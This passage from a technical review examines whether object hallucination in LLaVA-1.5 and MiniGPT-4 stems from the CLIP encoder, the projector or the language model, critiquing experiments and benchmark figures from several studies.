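| Original Vicuna-13B | Object list | 87.9 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Vicuna-13B from LLaVA-1.5 | Object list | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

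Jing and colleagues conclude that the language model is reliable when it has correct information, so the errors must come mainly from the encoder or the projector.

But listing the objects in the prompt turns the question into a text lookup. If the list contains a person, a table and a pizza, the model can answer a question about a chair by checking whether the word "chair" is there. The list is also always complete, because both it and the correct answers come from COCO's labels. Visual tokens don't name objects and may miss some, so the model has to determine whether 576 vectors contain enough evidence of a chair. A language prior should matter most when that evidence is vague, and the list removes the vagueness. The near-perfect scores do show that LLaVA-1.5's language model understands the questions and does not say "yes" regardless of its input.

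The language model did less well in Jing and colleagues' other test. They wrote yes-or-no questions about attributes and relations, such as whether a dog is standing on a table, and again supplied the correct facts as text. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna from LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.3 per cent of the attribute questions and 63.2 per cent of the relation questions correctly. With the image instead of the text, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.7 and 67.6 per cent respectively. Vicuna's errors show that a language model can answer wrongly even when given the correct facts, though these errors are not object hallucinations.

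### CLIP and the projector on their own

To test the encoder, Jing and colleagues gave CLIP an image and two sentences of the form "There is a chair in the image", one naming an object in the picture and the other an absent one. CLIP chose the true sentence 83.3 per cent of the time with random absent objects, 87.3 per cent with popular ones and 86.0 per cent with adversarial ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one example, LLaVA reported a bed that wasn't in the picture, and CLIP gave "a bed is in the image" a probability of 0.82 against 0.18 for "a bird is in the image".

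CLIP did worst with random objects, which should be the easiest to rule out, so the differences between the three scores may be mostly noise.

For the projector, Jing and colleagues asked whether it discards information. They define the usable information that features Φ carry about a label Y as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \Phi)$$

Here H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the features, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | Φ) is the uncertainty that remains after the best classifier of a given type uses them. If the projector loses nothing, the result is the same before and after it. In practice, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors, and compared their accuracy on each side of the projector.

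| Dataset | Before the projector (% correct) | After the projector (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.27 | 96.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.78 | 81.02 |
| ImageNet | 71.97 | 70.83 |

The losses are all under two points. But these datasets have one label per picture, usually for the main subject. The probes show that the projector preserves what a classifier needs to recognise a main subject, and provide little evidence about less prominent objects, such as a half-hidden chair at the back of a room.

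Jing and colleagues still suspect the projector, because its output has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the word vectors of a matching caption. When they trained it to raise that similarity, POPE accuracy changed by little more than a point, increasing in some versions and decreasing in others.

### CLIP on the questions LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong

Ren and colleagues tested CLIP only on questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, using the random version of POPE on COCO images. They measured the similarity between each image and the text "A photo of a [object]" and used it to decide whether the object was present. CLIP was right on 83.0 per cent of these questions. They conclude that the encoder usually detects the objects and that the language model is the main cause of the errors.

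However, Ren and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a "no" about an object that is there. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they report a precision of 92.13 per cent and a recall of 72.80 per cent, which works out at about 501 wrong answers in 3,000. Only about 93 of those were hallucinations in the usual sense. CLIP's own precision and recall in the test, 83.71 and 98.33 per cent, make it possible to separate the two kinds of error:

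| LLaVA-1.5's mistake | Approximate number | CLIP correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denied an object that was present | 408 | 98 |
| Confirmed an object that was absent | 93 | 15 |

Always answering "present" would have scored about 82 per cent, almost the same as CLIP. For the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 classified as present, CLIP made the same mistake about 85 per cent of the time. So the result supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion for missed objects but counts against it for invented ones.

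It doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the information either. A similarity score has no natural cut-off for counting an object as present, and a low cut-off would produce this pattern of accepting nearly everything.

### Why similar figures led to opposite conclusions

| | Jing and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | POPE images, whatever LLaVA-1.5 answered | Only questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong |
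| CLIP's task | Choose between a present and an absent object | Judge one object at a time |
| CLIP's accuracy, random version (%) | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Score possible without the image (%) | 50 | About 82 |
| LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the sample (%) | 87 to 91 | 0, by selection |

Jing and colleagues compare CLIP with a model that is right about 90% of the time, so CLIP looks like the weak component. LLaVA-1.5 is wrong on every question in Ren and colleagues' sample, so almost any other classifier would look better. Testing LLaVA-1.5 only on questions that CLIP got wrong would favor LLaVA-1.5 in the same way.

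Both tests also share a fault. CLIP matches images with text using a single summary vector for the whole image, not the patch vectors that LLaVA-1.5 uses. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) measured how much this matters by testing LLaVA-1.5-7B and the CLIP model it uses on the same matching tasks. On MMVP-VLM, a set of pairs that differ in visual details such as whether an object is present, which way it faces or how many there are, CLIP got 20.7 per cent of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 49.6 per cent. On pairs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2 per cent.

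Li, Koh and Du then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. Its accuracy on the left-or-right pairs was 8.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for a version trained the same way on the patch vectors. The patch vectors probably matter more for judging an object's position than its presence, so the gap may be smaller for POPE's questions. Still, a poor matching score for CLIP is weak evidence that the information never reached the language model.

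The language model can also make up for some weaknesses in the visual features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP, so that the visual features carried less context from the rest of the image. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. The same encoder fault may therefore cause a hallucination with one language model but not another.

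### Answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues' other experiment compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-word probabilities with the image (p<sub>m</sub>) and without it (p<sub>u</sub>). They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_{y} p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

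The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the language prior dominated in those cases.

Weak visual evidence would have the same effect. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 without the image. If a clear view of a chair raises that to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If a blurred shape raises it only to 0.6, the divergence is 0.02. The language prior is the same in both cases, so the lower value comes entirely from the poor view.

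The text-only answers also suggest that a strong prior is unlikely on these questions. Without the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 47.6 per cent of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it said "yes" for about 45 per cent of the present objects and 50 per cent of the absent ones, which is close to random guessing. A prior could have more influence in a long description, where the earlier text makes some objects much more likely than others.

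Ren and colleagues cite their remedy as further evidence. It pushes the model's answer away from the one it would give without the image. With it, accuracy on the random questions rose from 83.3 to 87.0 per cent. But their baseline sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, which itself adds mistakes. In Jing and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.4 per cent without any correction.

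Two papers also raise broader doubts about whether the success of this kind of remedy reveals the cause of hallucination. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the POPE gains from similar methods are misleading. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined three such methods, though not Ren and colleagues'. The corrections were almost unrelated to whether the model was hallucinating, and random noise of the same size worked at least as well in captions.

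### What probes can show

Bendre and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using POPE questions that the model had answered with "yes", they trained a linear probe at each layer of the language model to tell present objects from absent ones. The probes could do this from layer 8 onwards, while the wrong "yes" became detectable at layer 12. So the language model had received at least some of the evidence it needed before the wrong answer emerged.

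A probe is a new classifier trained on the correct answers, so it may pick up a faint signal that the model itself doesn't use. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes.

Probes don't always find the correct answer, either. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example where a probe on LLaVA indicated a bench that was not in the picture, and the model's description then mentioned benches, so the error was already in the internal features. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), however, cites 2025 work in which answers read directly from the encoder were better than the complete model's on tasks that depend heavily on vision.

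### Giving the model an object detector's results

Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, compared detection and answering question by question. They used MiniGPT-v2, the successor to MiniGPT-4, and attached a pretrained object detector to its vision encoder. This is how the two did on 3,000 adversarial POPE questions:

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
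| Detector right | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

The detector was right on 308 (62 per cent) of the 499 questions that the model got wrong. Shang and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the objects and that the fault lies in the connection between the visual features and the language model. But the detector has many trained layers of its own, so, as with a probe, its success shows only that the information can be recovered. The information may not be in a form the language model can easily use. The detector also got the other 191 questions wrong, which is too many to ignore.

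They then added the detector's list of objects and positions to the prompt. Unlike Jing and colleagues, they kept the image and used a list that could contain mistakes. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 89.9 per cent, almost the same as the detector's 90.1 per cent, so LLaVA-1.5 seems to have followed the list closely.

Adding the detector's list of objects to the prompt raised the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, here with LLaMA 2 as its language model, from 57.7 to only 70.7 per cent. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly confirmed about 82 per cent of the absent objects without the list and about 55 per cent with it, which is 832 false yeses. The detector made only 296 mistakes of any kind in the comparison with MiniGPT-v2, so similar detector errors could explain little more than a third of the false yeses. In most of these cases, MiniGPT-4 said "yes" even though the list in its prompt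 did not include the object, and better vision would not fix these errors.

Shang and colleagues got MiniGPT-4 to 88.1 per cent by training 20 extra input vectors, placed between the image and the list, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model could use the list, but it needed training to do so.

### Retraining CLIP and putting it back

Replacing the encoder is a more direct test of its role. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) first introduces a harder test for CLIP. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones, which GPT-4 wrote by adding absent objects or removing or altering details. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 chose the correct caption for 23.3 per cent of the images, compared with 3.6 per cent expected from guessing.

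This result looks far worse than the 83 to 87 per cent in Jing and colleagues' test partly because the correct caption has to beat all 27 others. If an encoder had a 95 per cent chance of preferring the correct caption to each wrong one, and the comparisons were independent, it would succeed on only 25 per cent of images. Some of the wrong captions only leave out a real object, so choosing one of them isn't a hallucination.

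Liu, Ji and colleagues then trained CLIP on 16,000 images with similar wrong captions, and its score rose to 88.8 per cent. Training on just 160 images raised the score from about 20 to 60 per cent. CLIP may already have encoded most of the objects and needed only a little training to give them more weight. It may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's edits from their wording.

Finally, they trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the new encoder. The POPE rows in the table are approximate rates calculated from the precision and recall they report. They give the new model's accuracy on COCO as 81.2 per cent, but their precision and recall imply about 88. NoCaps includes objects outside COCO's categories.

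| Test of LLaVA-1.5 | Original CLIP (%) | Retrained CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, COCO | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, COCO | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| Absent objects confirmed, COCO | 20 | 9 |
| Present objects denied, COCO | 8 | 15 |
| Absent objects confirmed, NoCaps | 37 | 20 |
| Present objects denied, NoCaps | 7 | 16 |

The new encoder more than halved the false yeses on COCO but nearly doubled the missed objects, so much of the change is a shift towards answering "no". Some of it is a real improvement, because the gap between the yes-rates for present and absent objects grew by about five points on COCO and nine on NoCaps. The encoder therefore contributes to false yeses, and more so on less familiar pictures.

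The descriptions hardly changed. A gain of 65 points on the caption test reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by only 1.4 points, with almost the same length and coverage. This suggests that most of the false objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions have another cause. But the retraining targeted CLIP's matching score, which depends on the summary vector, and may have changed the patch vectors that LLaVA-1.5 reads less. The encoder could therefore still be causing many of these errors.

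Jing and colleagues tried much the same retraining on LLaVA-1.5-7B and gained less than one point of accuracy on each version of POPE. They also left CLIP unchanged and added instruction examples that asked for descriptions of marked regions, which again gained less than one point. Since changing the encoder and changing the training examples helped equally little, the results don't show which component is faulty.

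### Separating perception from expectation with DO-Bench

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to attribute individual errors to either poor perception or prior expectation. They generated 124 scenes with an image model. Each scene contains an object that is unusual there and lacks a typical one, which they had edited out. They asked ten questions per scene about these two objects, 1,240 in total.

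To test perception, they asked about the unusual object in close-up views, one showing it with its immediate surroundings and one showing it alone. The perception score is 100 minus the average percentage of objects that the model missed in these views. To test expectation, they kept the whole image and put a statement that contradicts it before the question. For a present object, the user "suspects", "believes" or "is certain" that it is not there. The second score is

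$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \frac{A + B}{2}\right)$$

where A is the average error rate for present objects, from the neutral question to the most certain statement, and B is the same for absent objects. Random answers would score about 50.

| Model | Perception score | PriorRobust | Yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.3 | 14.0 | 57.7 |
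| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 55.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 did much worse than chance on PriorRobust, which means it usually accepted the false statement. Its precision and recall imply that the 7-billion-parameter version said "yes" to 62 per cent of questions about absent objects and only 38 per cent of those about present ones. Doubling the size of the language model made its performance worse. Wang and colleagues saw similar trends across models in a check on 50 real photographs.

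But DO-Bench measures whether a model's answers follow the user's claim that an object is present over the evidence in the image, which is different from measuring the effect of a language prior. A model could reject the user's false claims and still describe chairs in dining rooms that have none.

The perception score has a different weakness. It counts only missed objects, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100. The larger LLaVA-1.5 has both a higher perception score and a higher yes-rate, so yes-bias may explain some of its apparent advantage in perception. Close-up views also help both components, giving the encoder more detail of the object and the language model less clutter to search through. If a model finds a cup in the close-up after missing it in the full scene, either component could have caused the original mistake.

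## What the projector does to hallucination

The projector sits between the vision encoder and the language model, so a fault in it could be mistaken for a fault in either. Jing and colleagues suspected that it contributed to hallucination, although the accuracy of linear probes fell by less than two points between its input and its output. Later experiments suggest that it adds little to LLaVA-1.5's errors on yes-or-no questions. Its effect on long descriptions and the effect of MiniGPT-4's Q-Former are less clear, because most comparisons change several parts of the model at once.

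### Three projector designs

In the 7-billion-parameter versions, Vicuna reads vectors of 4,096 numbers. The original LLaVA produces them by multiplying each patch vector x<sub>i</sub> by one learned matrix W and adding a constant vector b:

$$h_i = W x_i + b, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{4096\times1024}, \quad i = 1,\dots,256$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrices with a nonlinear function φ between them, and has more patches:

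$$h_i = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2, \qquad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{4096\times1024}, \; W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{4096\times4096}, \quad i = 1,\dots,576$$

The function φ, called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero. MiniGPT-4 first reduces the image to 32 vectors of 768 numbers and then applies a linear map:

$$(q_1,\dots,q_{32}) = \text{Q-Former}(x_1,\dots,x_{256}), \qquad h_j = W q_j + b, \quad W \in \mathbb{R}^{4096\times768}$$

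The original LLaVA's linear map has four times as many outputs as inputs, so in general a second matrix could undo it exactly. It can still shrink a difference between two patches until it barely affects Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5's MLP could lose some information when GELU flattens negative numbers, but its 4,096 intermediate values leave a lot of redundancy. Both designs process each patch separately and keep the patches in order, so they cannot mix up the left and right sides of the picture.

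The Q-Former has to leave out much more of the image than LLaVA-1.5's projector, because it outputs 24,576 numbers per image, while the projector receives 589,824. In MiniGPT-4, the Q-Former also does not receive the user's question, so it may drop a small cup that the user then asks about. InstructBLIP's Q-Former does receive the question.

If the projector loses the information about a cup in the image, the most direct result is that the model fails to mention the cup. The model hallucinates if the features become too vague to rule out an absent object, or if the language model fills the gap with something likely. Measuring how much information a projector loses therefore gives only indirect evidence about hallucination.

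### What the developers tested

Liu and colleagues turned the original LLaVA into LLaVA-1.5 one change at a time and recorded the score on MME after each. The perception score on MME has a maximum of 2,000. These are the first six changes, all with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

| Change, in order | MME score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 809.6 | |
| Add the VQA-v2 question-answering data | 1,197.0 | 387.4 |
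| Add an instruction to answer briefly | 1,323.8 | 126.8 |
| Replace the linear layer with the MLP | 1,355.2 | 31.4 |
| Add four more datasets of questions and text in images | 1,377.6 | 22.4 |
| Add questions about image regions | 1,426.5 | 48.9 |
| Raise the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels | 1,450.0 | 23.5 |

The new projector added 31 points on MME, less than a tenth of the gain from VQA-v2. The size of the gain may depend on the order of the changes, since Liu and colleagues tried the MLP only after adding the question-answering data. MME covers much more than object hallucination, and they report only the total score, so the 31 points could all have come from other kinds of question. They ran POPE only on the finished models, so the 14-point rise in adversarial F1 from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 can't be credited to the projector.

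Zhu and colleagues trained three variants of MiniGPT-4 in the same way as the standard model and tested them on two question-answering datasets:

| Version | A-OKVQA (% correct) | GQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MiniGPT-4 | 58.2 | 32.2 |
| Without the Q-Former | 56.9 | 33.4 |
| Three linear layers instead of one | 49.7 | 31.0 |
| Q-Former trained further | 52.1 | 28.0 |

Without the Q-Former, the encoder's output goes straight through the linear layer to Vicuna, which gets about eight times as many visual tokens. One score rose by 1.2 points and the other fell by 1.3. Both should have risen clearly if the Q-Former had been discarding much of what these questions require.

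Both variants with more trainable weights did worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that one layer is enough given their limited training data. They describe the two variants as slightly worse, but the three-layer variant scored 8.5 points lower on A-OKVQA.

Other weaknesses may have hidden an effect of the Q-Former. When Zhu and colleagues also adapted Vicuna's weights and added question-answering data, the standard design's GQA score rose from 32.2 to 43.5, so the projector was probably not the main limit on the original score. They measured CHAIR only for the standard model, so these results don't show whether any variant hallucinates fewer objects.

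### Comparing finished models

Papers sometimes treat simple projectors as an improvement on Q-Formers. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a paper on reducing object hallucination, says that LLaVA and Qwen-VL use simpler linear projection and that this improves overall performance. The claim appears in its review of earlier work, and the paper does not test it. Qwen-VL is also a poor example of linear projection, because it compresses the image to 256 tokens with learned queries, much as a Q-Former does.

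Liu and colleagues' POPE results include models of both kinds:

| Model | Connection to the language model | Image-text pairs | Instruction examples | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 129 million | None | 89.6 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 129 million | 1.2 million | 87.7 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Original LLaVA, 7B | Linear layer | 595,000 | 158,000 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
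| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | MLP | 558,000 | 665,000 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 |

Both Q-Former models beat the original LLaVA on every version, and BLIP-2 beats LLaVA-1.5 on the random version. The two Q-Former models differ by 9 points on the adversarial version, and the two LLaVA models differ by 14. Because models with similar projectors differ this much, the table can't show which type of projector is better. The models also differ in image resolution and in whether training changed the language model.

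LLaVA-1.5's lead over InstructBLIP depends on who ran the test. In Jayakumar and Thilak's, the two models had similar F1 scores.

Comparing image descriptions doesn't rank the projectors any more clearly. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of 80-word descriptions, LLaVA's hallucination rate falls between those of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use a Q-Former.

Li and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP did best in their CHAIR test because its training data came from many public datasets with short texts. Many other models learned from longer examples written by a language model, and those examples may contain invented details.

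Liu and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former could also affect how long answers are. InstructBLIP's instruction tuning changes only the Q-Former, so the visual tokens have to indicate whether the answer should be long or short. They suspect that the Q-Former has too little capacity to do this well. In their example, InstructBLIP answers only "yes" when a user asks whether a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation. If they are right, a Q-Former can lower CHAIR by making descriptions shorter, even if it conveys the image no more accurately.

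### Testing MiniGPT-4 with and without its Q-Former

*AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied how vision-language models respond to computer-generated images, and compared versions of MiniGPT-4 with and without a Q-Former.

Gao and colleagues made a synthetic counterpart for each image in POPE and AMBER. GPT-4V described the original, GPT-3.5 corrected and shortened the description using human annotations, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced several candidates. They rejected candidates in which an automatic tool found extra or missing objects, and chose among the rest by similarity to the original and its annotations. They then asked the same questions about both images. Their "hallucination bias" is the difference between a model's scores on the original and synthetic images.

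For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the CHAIR score for AMBER descriptions rose from 7.2 per cent on the originals to 12.1 per cent on the synthetic images. On POPE's adversarial questions, the model's accuracy fell from 79.7 to 74.7 per cent. But judging by its accuracy and yes-rates, it confirmed about 31 per cent of absent objects in the originals and 30 per cent in the synthetic images, while the share of present objects it denied rose from about 9 to 21 per cent. The fall in accuracy therefore came from missing more objects rather than inventing more. Some of the apparent misses may have been correct answers about objects the generator had left out.

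The MiniGPT-4 version without a Q-Former had a smaller difference between original and synthetic images. Its visual tokens for each pair of images were also closer together. Gao and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former amplifies the bias. However, the version with the Q-Former used Vicuna and the one without it used LLaMA-2-Chat, so the change of language model could explain the result.

The size of the bias is also a poor guide to how much a model hallucinates. AMBER's existence questions all concern absent objects, and Gao and colleagues report these results for two sizes of MiniGPT-4:

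| Model | Absent objects rejected, originals (%) | Absent objects rejected, synthetic images (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 10.7 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 82.8 | 60.2 | 22.6 |

The smaller model has almost no bias because it fails on nearly every question, regardless of the image. So a smaller bias without the Q-Former isn't evidence that the model hallucinates fewer objects.

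Gao and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA projectors has the same problems. They found a bias of 6.41 with a single linear layer and 4.35 with an MLP, but the two versions had different language models. On POPE's adversarial questions, the MLP version instead had the larger gap in accuracy between original and synthetic images, at 5.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 compared with 0.9 for the original LLaVA, which has the linear layer. However, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to over 90 per cent of those questions for both kinds of image, which left little room for a difference.

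### Comparisons with matched training

Fang, Qin and colleagues (*LLaVA-UHD v4*, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison, though not on either 2023 model. They connected the SigLIP 2 vision encoder to the language model Qwen3 in two ways, with the same training data and number of visual tokens. One used a resampler, which, like a Q-Former, collects information from the whole image with learned queries. The other used an MLP that merges each block of neighbouring patches into one token, so it also compresses the image but keeps a rough layout.

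In the table, compression of 4 or 16 times means that one visual token replaces 4 or 16 patches. HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and for errors caused by language priors. The average covers eight benchmarks, including HallusionBench.

| Compression | Training examples | HallusionBench, resampler | HallusionBench, MLP | Average, resampler | Average, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 million | 46.2 | 49.1 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
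| 4 times | 8 million | 49.1 | 56.3 | 66.6 | 73.3 |
| 16 times | 4 million | 49.5 | 50.5 | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| 16 times | 8 million | 49.1 | 51.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 times | 16 million | 54.3 | 51.5 | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The MLP has the higher average in every row and the higher HallusionBench score in four of the five. Its lead in the average score shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.4 with stronger compression and more data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the MLP having the image's spatial layout built in, while the resampler has to learn it from examples.

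This is the clearest evidence here for the simpler design, but it supports only weak conclusions about object hallucination. HallusionBench covers other kinds of error, and its result reversed in the setting with the most data. The resampler's results at the lower compression are also erratic, since doubling the training data reduced its average. Fang and colleagues also didn't test anything like MiniGPT-4's frozen Q-Former, which had been trained for a different language model.

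Earlier comparisons of general performance also conflict. Fang and colleagues cite *Honeybee* (2024), which attributes large gains to projectors that preserve local layout, and *MM1* (2024), which found that projector type hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens.

### Information lost on the way through

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how projectors change visual features. It tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, which has the same 576 patches and two-layer projector as LLaVA-1.5, along with Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, which compress the image.

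For each image x, they found the k other images with the most similar features, once before the projector and once after it. They then calculated the share of neighbours that stayed the same:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

R is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that are the same before and after the projector. If two of three are the same, R is 0.67. In LLaVA, images kept about half of their neighbours on average and at most 61.6 per cent, in one dataset with k = 100. In Qwen2.5-VL, they kept only about a tenth.

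An image's nearest neighbours can change without any information being lost. Suppose image A has features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 2), so B is A's nearest neighbour. A projector that triples the first number moves B to (3, 0) and makes C the nearest. Dividing the first number by three would restore the original features, so no information is lost. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be measuring a change in representation and not a true loss.

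They also tested whether they could still use the features to find images of the same bird species in a collection covering 200 species. The table shows how often at least one of the five nearest images was of the right species.

| Model | Before the projector (%) | After the projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7 | 26.4 |

LLaVA's score for finding the right bird species fell by about a fifth after projection, so its projector seems to make some fine distinctions less prominent. Qwen2.5-VL's score more than doubled, even though its images lost most of their original neighbours. Across individual images in LLaVA, the correlation between keeping neighbours and finding the right species was only about 0.1. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor measure of useful information. Confusing two bird species is also a different error from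 reporting a bird that isn't there.

To locate losses within an image, Li, Tang and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct each original patch vector from the projector's output. They used the squared error of each reconstruction to estimate the loss for that patch. In one example, a user asked for the fifth number in a photograph and LLaVA wrongly answered "18". Several of the patches needed for the answer were among those with the highest loss.

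In one study, high reconstruction loss in the relevant image patches predicted where models struggled to answer questions. This fits the idea that the projector blurs small details, but the correlation doesn't show that the projector caused the mistakes. Patches showing small numbers, for example, may be hard both to reconstruct and to read. The reconstruction network may also fail to recover information that Vicuna could use.

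### Replacing the projector's caption training

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) shortened and then removed caption training, the first stage of LLaVA-1.5's recipe, to see what it contributes.

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5's encoder, type of projector and training data, but a smaller language model, MobileLLaMA, to make many training runs affordable. After the usual instruction tuning, the average score on 16 benchmarks was 30.9 with no caption training, 37.1 with 10 per cent of the image-caption pairs, 37.7 with 20 per cent and 38.2 with all of them. A tenth of the pairs therefore gave about 85 per cent of the gain, and a fifth gave about 93 per cent. POPE was not among the 16 benchmarks.

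Two projectors were trained with Vicuna 1.5 7B from the same random starting weights but on different caption datasets. Averaging their weights produced a projector that did slightly better overall than either original. When two projectors had started from different random weights, averaging them reduced the captioning score from about 80 to 0.7. Many different projectors can therefore work, but mixing two good ones arbitrarily may not produce another good one.

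Gröger and colleagues conclude that caption training mostly moves the visual features into a range the language model can handle, and that precise links between images and words come later. To test this, they calculated a projector without training or captions. Their method, PORTAL, needs patch vectors from about 1,000 unlabelled images and the vectors the language model uses for its vocabulary.

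For each set, PORTAL calculates the mean μ, the 512 directions in which the vectors vary most, V, and the amount of variation along each direction, σ. With s for the visual vectors and t for the language model's, it sets the first layer of the projector to

$$W_1 = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^{\top}, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1\mu_s$$

and makes the second layer pass its input on unchanged. The formula pairs the visual direction with the most variation with the language direction with the most variation, then the second with the second, and so on. If the visual vectors vary by 2 along a direction and the language vectors by 0.1 along its partner, PORTAL multiplies by 0.05. It has no information about which patches show a chair or which token means "chair". The model has to learn those links during instruction tuning.

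Gröger and colleagues also explain why such a rough match could be enough. The language models they tested normalise vectors before calculating attention, so a token's direction matters and its length doesn't. They measured how widely the directions are spread by the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. It was 0.23 for CLIP's patch vectors and 0.05 to 0.06 for the language models' vocabulary vectors. A random projector left the figure at 0.23, while PORTAL reduced it to about 0.1. They prove that if all tokens had mean zero and equal length, the square of this spread would depend only on the covariance matrix Σ:

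$$\omega^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}$$

Matching the covariance would then match the spread of directions too. Real tokens vary in length, so the formula is only approximate for them.

The POPE results below compare models that started with the usual caption training, a random projector, or PORTAL. Every model then received the same instruction tuning as LLaVA-1.5.

| Language model | Vision encoder | F1, caption-trained | F1, random start | F1, PORTAL |
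|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | CLIP | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | SigLIP | 84.6 | 79.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CLIP | 85.7 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | CLIP | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | CLIP | 85.3 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | CLIP | 84.1 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CLIP | 82.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 |

The first row shows LLaVA-1.5's combination of parts. Skipping the caption stage lowered its score by 0.2 points, and PORTAL raised it by 0.2. Gröger and colleagues trained each version from one random seed, so differences this small may be chance. The caption stage helped this model on other tasks. Its average over the 16 benchmarks was 48.0 with caption training, 44.9 with a random start and 47.4 with PORTAL.

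With SigLIP, however, the random start lowered the POPE score by 5.5 points, and PORTAL avoided this drop. A badly scaled projector can therefore cause errors that instruction tuning doesn't fix.

PORTAL matches or beats caption training in all seven rows, by up to 2.2 points. Gröger and colleagues suggest that PORTAL may slightly reduce hallucination. They report only F1, though, so the gains could come from fewer missed objects instead.

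Their other tests weaken the case for any particular projector design. With LLaMA 3.2 1B and caption training, an MLP averaged 41.6 on the 16 benchmarks and a linear layer averaged 39.9, which agrees with the small advantage Liu and colleagues found. With PORTAL, the linear layer scored higher, 44.7 against 44.2. The MLP's usual advantage may therefore come partly from how well each projector starts out.

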